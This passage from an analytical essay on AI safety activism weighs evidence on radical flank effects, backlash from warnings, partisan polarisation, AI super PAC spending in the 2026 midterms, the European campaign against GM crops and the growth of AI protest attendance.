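| Support for the second, moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| **Climate (100-point scale)** | | |
| How radical the moderate group's tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with the moderate group | 53.8 | 59.0 |
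| Support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Support for the moderate group rose slightly in both experiments. Cohen's *d* was about 0.14 each time, which means the average person who had read about radical tactics supported the group more than roughly 56 percent of the others did. This gain did not depend on people's political party. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Support for the wider cause did not change measurably in either experiment.

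The radical group's tactics did much more than its agenda to shape how people saw the moderate group. Demanding an end to all fossil fuel use within a year, rather than a 15-year phase-out in cars and heating, made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would do little by itself to make PauseAI's call for a pause look moderate.

Both experiments are poor guides to civil disobedience because the radical versions included violence or calls for it. They also give no reason to welcome violence. They measured how survey participants rated two invented groups, and could not measure injuries, arrests, new laws against protest or how opponents would use the story. No participants read about the moderate group alone, so the experiments cannot show whether that group would have done better or worse without an ally.

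Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of protests by a real, nonviolent group, Just Stop Oil. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, they surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain just before and just after a week in November 2022 when the group repeatedly blocked the motorway around London. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

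That rise is not all a radical flank effect, because a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, though the link was weak. A one-point rise in awareness went with a rise of 0.09 points in support, and average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. If the link is causal, it accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

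The French researchers also looked for a radical flank effect and found none. Their sample was probably large enough to find one. If they divided their 8,001 participants evenly among the five conditions, they had about 1,600 in each, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the American experiments. The effect therefore does not always occur, and it seems to be small when it does.

### Can the public tell the groups apart?

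Simpson and colleagues suggest that a radical group makes a moderate one look reasonable only if people compare the two. If people see them as a single movement, their dislike of the radical group may spread to the moderate one. The experiments made comparison easy by giving each group its own name and description and presenting one straight after the other. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink, and perhaps turn into harm, if opponents persuade the public that the groups are closely linked.

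AI groups are poorly placed to benefit from contrast because they are easy to confuse. Three of them have similar names (PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI), and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", although he had only posted on its server. Leicht's claim that the public will blame experts for what activists do also depends on people failing to tell groups apart.

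A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's case for a movement, doubted that the public would judge PauseAI and PauseAI US separately. The reader was probably right, because withdrawing an endorsement informs people who follow the movement closely, but everyone else still sees two organisations with nearly the same name. Renaming one of them would probably do more to separate them.

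A moderate group can benefit from a confrontational one only if people hear about both. They don't need to know the groups in advance, since the American experiments used invented ones. Outside an experiment, however, the press may report only on the confrontational group, as it largely did in Britain. Friends of the Earth could still benefit there because many people already knew of it. Someone who learns from a news report that Stop AI has blocked an office, and has never heard of PauseAI, has nothing to compare it with.

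A moderate group can improve its chances by publicly stating its own rules and demands before an incident, as Elmore did when she broke with Stop AI's founders. Simpson and colleagues think such explicit distance could strengthen the contrast between the groups. But if a group privately welcomed another's lawbreaking while condemning it in public, opponents would have good evidence that the two were one movement.

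### How far the climate results apply to AI

Academics who study social movements think the effectiveness of disruption depends on how popular the cause is. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69 percent of 120 experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for well-known, popular causes, such as action on climate change. Only 30 percent thought so for well-known but unpopular causes, such as opposition to vaccines. The public is more sceptical. *An expert survey on social movements and protest* cites a poll in which 78 percent of people in Britain thought disruptive protests hindered their cause.

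AI safety fits neither category well. Most people tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but few rank it among their main concerns or could name a group that campaigns about it. Publicity should help AI campaigners more than it helped Just Stop Oil, because nearly everyone had already heard of climate change. Insulate Britain may be a closer parallel. It blocked major roads to demand better home insulation and was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing much more attention to a dull subject, and moderate groups then used that attention.

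Confrontational protest may also be riskier for a little-known cause. People with settled views on climate change can dislike a protester without changing those views, but people with no settled view of AI safety may get their first impression of it from a protester blocking a door. One proposal from research on the activist's dilemma is that a little-known movement might start with more extreme actions to get noticed and become more moderate later. That may work for a movement with one leadership, but it is harder when moderate groups already exist and are affected by the first impression that others make.

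Research on animal rights, a less popular cause than climate action, offers some evidence of this harm. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests could worsen people's attitudes to animals and make them less willing to help, at least in the short term. The group's later research suggests that the backlash fades. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because animal rights campaigners ask most people to change what they eat, while a pause on the most advanced AI would let people keep the chatbots they already use.

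The choice of target may matter as well. Just Stop Oil's motorway blockades did not make people more willing to act on climate change, but its blockades of oil depots seven months earlier apparently did. The two campaigns also differed in other ways, including that the depot protests involved more people. If the target made the difference, that would favour inconveniencing AI companies rather than commuters, as AI protesters have mostly done so far.

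## When do warnings strengthen the other side?

Even a campaign that avoids confrontation can provoke a backlash. A letter about a dangerous technology may persuade a government to build it, and a modest bill may lead an industry to spend millions against its sponsor. Voters may also reject a warning because they have come to see it as the other party's cause.

### Szilard's letter

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom the previous December, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. With help from other émigré physicists, Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. They told Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and asked him to help speed up American research.

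Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. The letter got the government involved, but it was only partly responsible for the full-scale project, which began in 1942, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. By 1945 Szilard no longer feared a German bomb and was organising a petition to restrict the use of the American one against Japan. The petition failed, and Einstein later regretted signing the letter.

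Keeping quiet might not have worked either, because governments were likely to hear about the bomb from somebody once the physics was public. Early in 1939 Szilard asked physicists abroad not to publish results about chain reactions. A team in Paris published anyway in April, and the same month two scientists in Hamburg told the German army that uranium might yield a powerful explosive.

Szilard warned Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that an enemy might already be working on one. The only remedy he offered was faster American research, so that the US would get the bomb first. This makes his warning an imperfect parallel for people who want to stop AI. A campaigner who says that superintelligence would give China control of the world, and offers no way to restrain both China and the US, invites the US to speed up its own research.

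### Did fear of AI create the AI companies?

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who fear superintelligence have sped up its development. To warn that a machine could overpower humanity, they first had to convince people that someone could build it, and some of those people then wanted to build it themselves.

Much of the evidence concerns early money and staff. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the cause, also invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that took the danger from AI seriously, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Between 2015 and 2022,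 leaders of the AI safety field also encouraged AI companies to hire people from the field.

Landau-Taylor says this was predictable. He recalls asking two prominent figures in 2013 whether their campaign might inspire the research they feared. Both apparently agreed that it might, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

These connections are good evidence that alarm about AI influenced who founded the companies and who first funded them. They are weaker evidence that AI would have developed much more slowly without it, because commercial results were attracting companies at the same time. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students easily won a leading image-recognition contest, and Google soon bought their company. Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger of extinction is negligible. Google researchers invented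 the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on.

The biggest rush of investment came after ChatGPT had found millions of users, rather than after the warnings of 2014 and 2015, which suggests that fear was not the main attraction for investors. But the warnings may still have contributed, because OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, might not have existed without them. Its founders' belief in very powerful AI may also have made them more willing to spend heavily on large models before anyone could show a profit.

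Alarm therefore probably helped determine who the early competitors were and may have brought the race forward by some years, while the prospect of profit made it as large as it is. Landau-Taylor similarly concedes that people who predicted an arms race in 2013 had imagined one between rival governments, not American companies competing for money.

The essay also predicts that if campaigners convince the US government of AI's importance, it will develop the technology for military purposes instead of stopping it. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, similarly complains that forecasts of imminent AGI eventually convinced the government, which then tried to seize the technology. There is some support for this. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons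 and mass surveillance of Americans. But private companies still do most of the research, and campaigners' warnings may not have caused the government's interest, since officials could see what the products could do.

On LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, one reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argued that government money could help safety more than it helped the race. The reader put annual spending at $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, an extra $1 billion for each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capability spending by half a percent. This assumes that the government would split the money evenly, and Szilard's experience suggests that a frightened government may not.

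Another reader recalled that fear of military interest had kept the field from approaching governments until two or three years earlier. If so, worry about starting a military race may have contributed to a commercial one, since the people avoiding officials were talking to technology entrepreneurs.

### How an issue comes to belong to one party

Many voters take their opinion on a technical subject from politicians they already trust. These party cues do little to divide people while leaders of both parties largely agree, but when the leaders disagree, their supporters tend to adopt their opposing views.

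*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2013 experiment by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus in which participants read strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. Some also learned where the parties stood, and the researchers varied whether the parties seemed sharply divided. When they did not, people tended to favour the side with the better argument. When they did, people followed their own party even if its argument was weak, and felt surer of the opinion they reached. A campaign with good evidence can therefore lose much of its advantage once the parties split.

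This happened with climate change. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In between, a Democratic administration had promoted the Kyoto treaty on emissions, most Republican leaders had opposed it, and former vice president Al Gore had become the best-known campaigner on the subject.

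Republican politicians and fossil fuel companies encouraged doubt about climate change, but prominent Democrats may also have added to it by speaking out. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that statements by leading Democrats were more common than statements by leading Republicans, and that Republican voters seemed to react against the Democrats' statements. Gore's support may have energised Democrats while leading Republicans to see climate change as the other side's issue. Correlations in news coverage cannot prove this, but the possibility is a reason for campaigners to be careful about which politicians they celebrate.

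### Has AI divided the parties?

In June 2025, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that majorities in both parties, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

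Polls from 2026 are more mixed. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes a June survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation. *Trump and AI* reports a September survey of 1,007 likely voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from later that month, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey.

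| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI industry needs guardrails | 82 percent | 77 percent | 5 | Tech.co |
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80 percent | 73 percent | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI needs more regulation | 74 percent | 61 percent | 13 | Navigator Research |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76 percent | 54 percent | 22 | Labow |
| Trump is handling AI policy badly | 86 percent | 18 percent | 68 | *Trump and AI* |

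Democrats and Republicans agree most about safety in general. They differ more about how much to regulate and how fast AI is moving, and they divide sharply when a question names the president. The table cannot show whether the parties have moved apart since 2025, because the questions and samples differ. One survey that repeated its question found that the parties had moved apart, at least in their views of companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point.

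Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. As in Pew's July survey, the largest group in the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent, trusted neither, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge.

The agreement on safety may be fragile, because many Republicans seem not to know where Trump stands. In the September survey, only 42 percent of them thought he put innovation before safety, while 28 percent thought he put safety first and 30 percent were unsure. The gap could widen once more of them learn his position and start to follow it.

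The November 2026 midterms may also have pushed the issue of AI towards one party. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. On the left, *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026) presents opposition to AI as part of a struggle against technology billionaires who sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration. This framing may recruit left-wing activists, but a Republican worried about AI could reasonably conclude that the movement doesn't want them.

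### What the industry's money bought

An industry that expects costly rules has good reason to organise against them. In the United States it can do this through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

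Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry's committees aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. This suggests that the committees formed more in response to legislation than to talk of extinction. A campaign that nobody expected to change the law would probably have attracted much less opposition.

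A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. Smaller committees on this side include Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two large networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries. More than 40 percent of that, $21.3 million, went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had co-written his state's law on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a slightly higher total, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First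 spending about $15 million for him.

Bores lost, but it is unclear how much of a success this was for the industry. The side that wanted regulation had outspent it by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His claim is plausible for New York, but national polls give it less support. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026 and 21 percent in October. Most of that rise came well after the June primary.

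Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, when it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of the AI money spent to support her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

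The committees that favour regulation also had mixed results. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, but also spent $960,000 in a primary supporting an Alabama Republican who lost in November. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. Because Democrats had such a good year, it is hard to tell from these results whether voters were punishing candidates for AI money.

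A committee can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, so claims about success rates also deserve suspicion. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, a model for the AI committees, claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races but had backed winners in 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

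Election results also don't show whether money deters legislators. A legislator who saw $8.1 million go into one New York district might drop a bill even if no committee spent money against them. The industry's losses should reduce that fear, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money also doesn't seem to have improved AI's image. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Americans became more worried over the year that AI was moving too fast.

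### Who pays for the alarm?

Opponents of AI campaigns often accuse them of astroturfing. After a September 2026 march in San Francisco, Eastman (2026) made the charge in the headline *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. David Sacks, who has started his own AI super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI.

Some of the payments behind this charge are real. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI pays the makers of popular online videos to cover the subject. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had together received just over 8,000. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media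 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

The fellowship required creators to cover a particular subject but not to take a particular view of it. Hank Green, whose channel ran the SciShow episode, still leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. But money can change how often an audience hears about a danger even if it doesn't change what the presenter believes. If one donor pays five creators to cover superintelligence in the same month, a viewer who sees all five may think that interest has spread by itself.

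The sponsorships would be astroturfing if creators hid them from viewers. ControlAI's chief executive discusses them openly, and the Future of Life Institute advertises its programme on its website, so they look more like ordinary advertising. The documented money went to people who make videos, which does not show that anyone paid the marchers. Leicht's concern that politicians discount organised support applies either way, because a critic can cite the sponsored videos to cast doubt on an unpaid march.

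The industry's own spending has been harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Each side says the other's money serves a private interest. The industry's committees say that "doomers" hold back American progress and promote rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included two of the AI safety movement's largest donors. This accusation resembles the charge of regulatory capture, and is hard to dismiss because Anthropic supports Public First. Anthropic replies that good policy requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The consumer group Public Citizen calls committees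 like Leading the Future "corporate supremacist" and says they exist to defeat candidates who would regulate their donors.

Some critics of the companies also worry about their own side's funding. Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but thinks many are "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit for AI fairness and accountability, says the money on both sides has polarised the field and made it harder to deal with AI's effects on civil rights.

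### Ways to limit the backlash

Campaigners try to keep AI from becoming one party's cause by recruiting sponsors from both. The Future of Life Institute points out that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right have endorsed the same declaration as Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left. In an experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people paid more attention to the quality of an argument when the parties were not far apart, which supports this approach.

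Climate campaigners also tried recruiting sponsors from both parties, with less encouraging results. In 2008 Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, one of her Republican predecessors, appeared together in an advertisement for climate action. Three years later Gingrich was seeking the Republican nomination for president and disowned it. By then the parties had already divided on climate, so sponsors from both parties may work better before a split than after one. AI campaigners still have time to try this, but a president's opposition could outweigh the support of many sponsors.

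Disclosing donors is meant to prevent a journalist or an opponent from exposing them later. In a 2007 experiment, Michael Pfau and colleagues found that messages from corporate front groups could shift opinion, but that the companies behind them suffered when people learned who had paid. This is evidence against hiding a sponsor, but it doesn't show that an open sponsor persuades anyone. Other research on advertising suggests that labels make people more sceptical of a message, so disclosure may make a campaign less persuasive now while reducing the risk of a scandal later. No published experiment seems to have measured this trade-off for AI campaigns.

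The third precaution is to demand limits that bind rival countries equally, as the nuclear freeze did. Polls suggest that support for caution weakens when it might mean falling behind. Balara (2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to racing ahead of countries such as China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a later Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet people were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A limit that also applied to China would answer much of this objection to slowing down.

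Calling for international coordination best answers the fear of losing an AI race, but it may also be the demand most likely to divide voters by party. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. The parties differ much less on guardrails and on putting safety before innovation.

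The wording may explain some of this. "Coordinating with other countries" can sound like giving up control to foreigners, while the same Republicans might support an enforceable limit on China. The Fox News question did not mention China or inspections, so it doesn't show how they would respond to a treaty that bound the US and China and let each inspect the other.

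## Have such movements changed policy?

In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments. The signatories included more than 60 British politicians. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to it. A couple of months later, it gave the institute early access to its next major model, which Miller (2026) finds notable in *One year of PauseAI UK*. The letter may have persuaded the company, but the press coverage may have embarrassed it, or it may have planned to give access anyway. Miller, who directs the group and was appealing for donations, had a reason to prefer the first explanation.

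### Why influence is hard to prove

An accident or scandal can alarm the public and prompt both protests and political action within a few weeks, so a protest may precede a new law without having caused it. Campaigners also often demonstrate when they think a law is already within reach, so the prospect of a law can cause the protest. Historians still dispute how far the nuclear freeze campaign influenced Reagan, even though they have his diary and his aides' memos.

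Researchers sometimes use the weather to test whether protests affect politics. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country, and rain kept people at home in some places. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared those places with similar ones that stayed dry. The dry places had bigger rallies and, in the following year's elections, more Republican votes. Since rain on one day in April should not otherwise affect an election 18 months later, the rallies probably made a difference. But the study concerned a large movement with powerful allies, and nobody has done a similar study of a campaign about a long-term technology risk.

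Another method is to compare countries after the same event. When the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan melted down in 2011, Germany's strong anti-nuclear movement organised mass protests and the government decided to close all the country's reactors, while France kept its reactors. This suggests that an existing movement can use a disaster to change policy, though Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so its politicians needed less persuading.

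### How Europe turned against modified crops

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe is the clearest case of a movement stopping a technology. Scientists change these crops' genes in the laboratory, for example so that soybeans survive a weedkiller. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 history written to draw lessons for AI campaigns, is based on a survey of six historians and 70 to 80 hours of reading. Its author discloses having taken part in AI protests.

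European activists began to question the safety of genetically modified crops in the 1980s, when most people had never heard of them. For about a decade they made little progress with the public. As late as 1996, British supermarkets were selling a tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified, and shoppers bought it because it was cheaper.

Three events then changed the public mood. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Later that year ships brought the first genetically modified soybeans from America to Europe, already mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

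None of these events was evidence that modified food was dangerous. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it discredited the officials who were telling people that modified food was safe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Newspapers also became more hostile, and according to *Go Mobilize* this mattered more than the amount of coverage.

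The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto, and others undressed at the World Food Summit. The history found no demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but opposition kept rising.

Campaigners had more success with supermarkets. The British chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own products, and by the spring of 1999 the other major supermarkets had followed. A supermarket could switch to ordinary soya at little cost, and once one chain advertised the change, its competitors risked losing customers. Shoppers had little reason to object, because the modified crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies.

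Governments acted at about the same time. Green parties were in office or in coalition in several countries, and from 1997 some governments banned genetically modified crops that the European Union (EU) had already approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The five held 30 of the 87 votes among EU governments, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The result was a de facto moratorium, in which approvals stopped although no law required it. *Go Mobilize* dates the moratorium's end to 2002, but the EU did not approve another modified crop until May 2004.

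The timing does not show how much of this was due to the campaign and how much to mad cow disease. Comparison with the United States helps a little, because the same companies sold the same crops there and met far less resistance. However, the United States had not only no mad cow crisis but also fewer campaigners on the subject and no Green ministers. Most plausibly, thesc­are and the campaign were both necessary, since mad cow disease alone gave people more reason to avoid beef than soybeans.

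### What the moratorium stopped

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's handling of genetically modified crops. The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in approving crops, and that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether genetically modified food was safe, or whether the EU could regulate it strictly. By then the EU had restarted approvals under a new law that required labels and tracing, so it did not have to change much in response to the ruling.

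The restrictions on farming lasted much longer than the moratorium. A 2015 law allowed each EU country to ban modified crops from its fields without showing that they were unsafe, and more than half did. By 2018 European farmers grew modified crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Europeans still use genetically modified crops, though. Their livestock eat tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it modified, and shops do not have to label the meat or milk. Farmers in the Americas and Asia also kept planting more. This mattered little to campaigners who wanted to keep the crops out of French fields, but a similar outcome would matter a great deal to people who fear superintelligence, because a system that escaped control in one country could kill people in all the others.

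The EU has been slower to decide about gene editing, a newer method that usually alters a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the existing rules for modified crops also covered edited ones, which pleased campaigners and dismayed many plant scientists. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a text in December 2025. Edited plants that breeders could also have produced by conventional means would be exempt from most of the rules, although seed sellers would still have to label them. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers would not qualify. The law would apply two years after it enters into force, so farmers could not use the looser rules before 2028. England, no longer in the EU, opened its own route to market for edited crops in November 2025.

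The older kind of modified crop remains under the strict rules. The campaign has kept these crops out of most European fields for more than 25 years, but it is losing the argument over the newer kind.

### Did the campaign block benefits on weak evidence?

Many scientists regard this success as a mistake. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed some 900 studies and found no good evidence that genetically modified crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and estimated that modified crops had raised yields by an average of 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and had reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries.

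European campaigns against genetically modified crops may also have harmed people far from Europe. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid, partly over health concerns and partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. Critics also blame campaigners for delays to Golden Rice, which scientists designed to reduce the vitamin A deficiency that blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024 after Greenpeace and others brought a case. Campaigners caused only part of the delay, because breeders also took years to develop varieties that yielded well.

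The campaign's other objections had better support. The British government ran trials on working farms, and researchers reported in 2003 that fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, seeds and insects than ordinary fields, because the weedkillers farmers used on them were so effective. Fields of modified maize had more wildlife than fields of ordinary maize. Many campaigners also disliked giving a few companies patents on seed, a political objection that safety tests could not resolve.

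On the whole, the criticism seems right about food but too sweeping about farming. The fear that most influenced shoppers, that modified food might harm them, had the weakest evidence. A campaign can clearly succeed without being right, so although the defeat of modified crops is encouraging evidence of what protest can achieve, it is not evidence that people who protest about AI have judged its dangers correctly.

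### How large are the AI protests?

Protests about advanced AI began in 2023 with very few people. In May that year, a small protest outside a talk by Sam Altman at University College London got wide coverage, partly because Altman was on a world tour and the press was already writing about AI policy. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind. In October 2023, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced demonstrations in seven places across six countries.

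The London march of 28 February 2026 was much bigger, but the counts differ. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak and cites Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 for the whole day. Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms, helped to organise the march. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", which no other account supports.

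PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, from the BBC to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that hundreds of people took part. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000 and says PauseAI described the rally as its largest so far.

| London protest | Reported attendance |
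|---|---|
| PauseAI UK's first, 2023 | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026, with Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| 21 November 2026 | Hundreds, or around 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026, led by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

Protests in other cities have been smaller or have a shorter history. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reported more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic when its shares began trading in November. Several hundred people gathered in Stockholm to demand a pause in AI development, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). The October walkout took place in many more locations across the United States, but crowds were sparse where reporters counted them.

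### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote after the February march that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling "approximately every 7 months", but described the growth as only "(very) roughly exponential". If 300 people came in February and the trend continued, about 730 would be expected nine months later (300 × 2^(9/7)). PauseAI's figure of 1,000 is well above that, while "hundreds" could include a crowd smaller than February's or one as large as the trend predicts.

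The estimated rate of growth depends heavily on which counts one chooses:

| February count | November count | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (only those who came for a pause) | 1,000 | About 3 months |
| 300 (peak) | 1,000 | About 5 months |
| 500 (whole day) | 1,000 | About 9 months |
| 300 (peak) | 500 (one reading of "hundreds") | About 12 months |

The figure of 150 comes from a reader of Miller's post, who pointed out that half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Counting only people who wanted a pause, the reader put attendance at four protests over two and a half years at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150. On average, attendance doubled about every ten months, but it hardly rose at first and then jumped. Miller accepted that the seven-month figure was not precise, and said turnout also depended on how much work the organisers put in.

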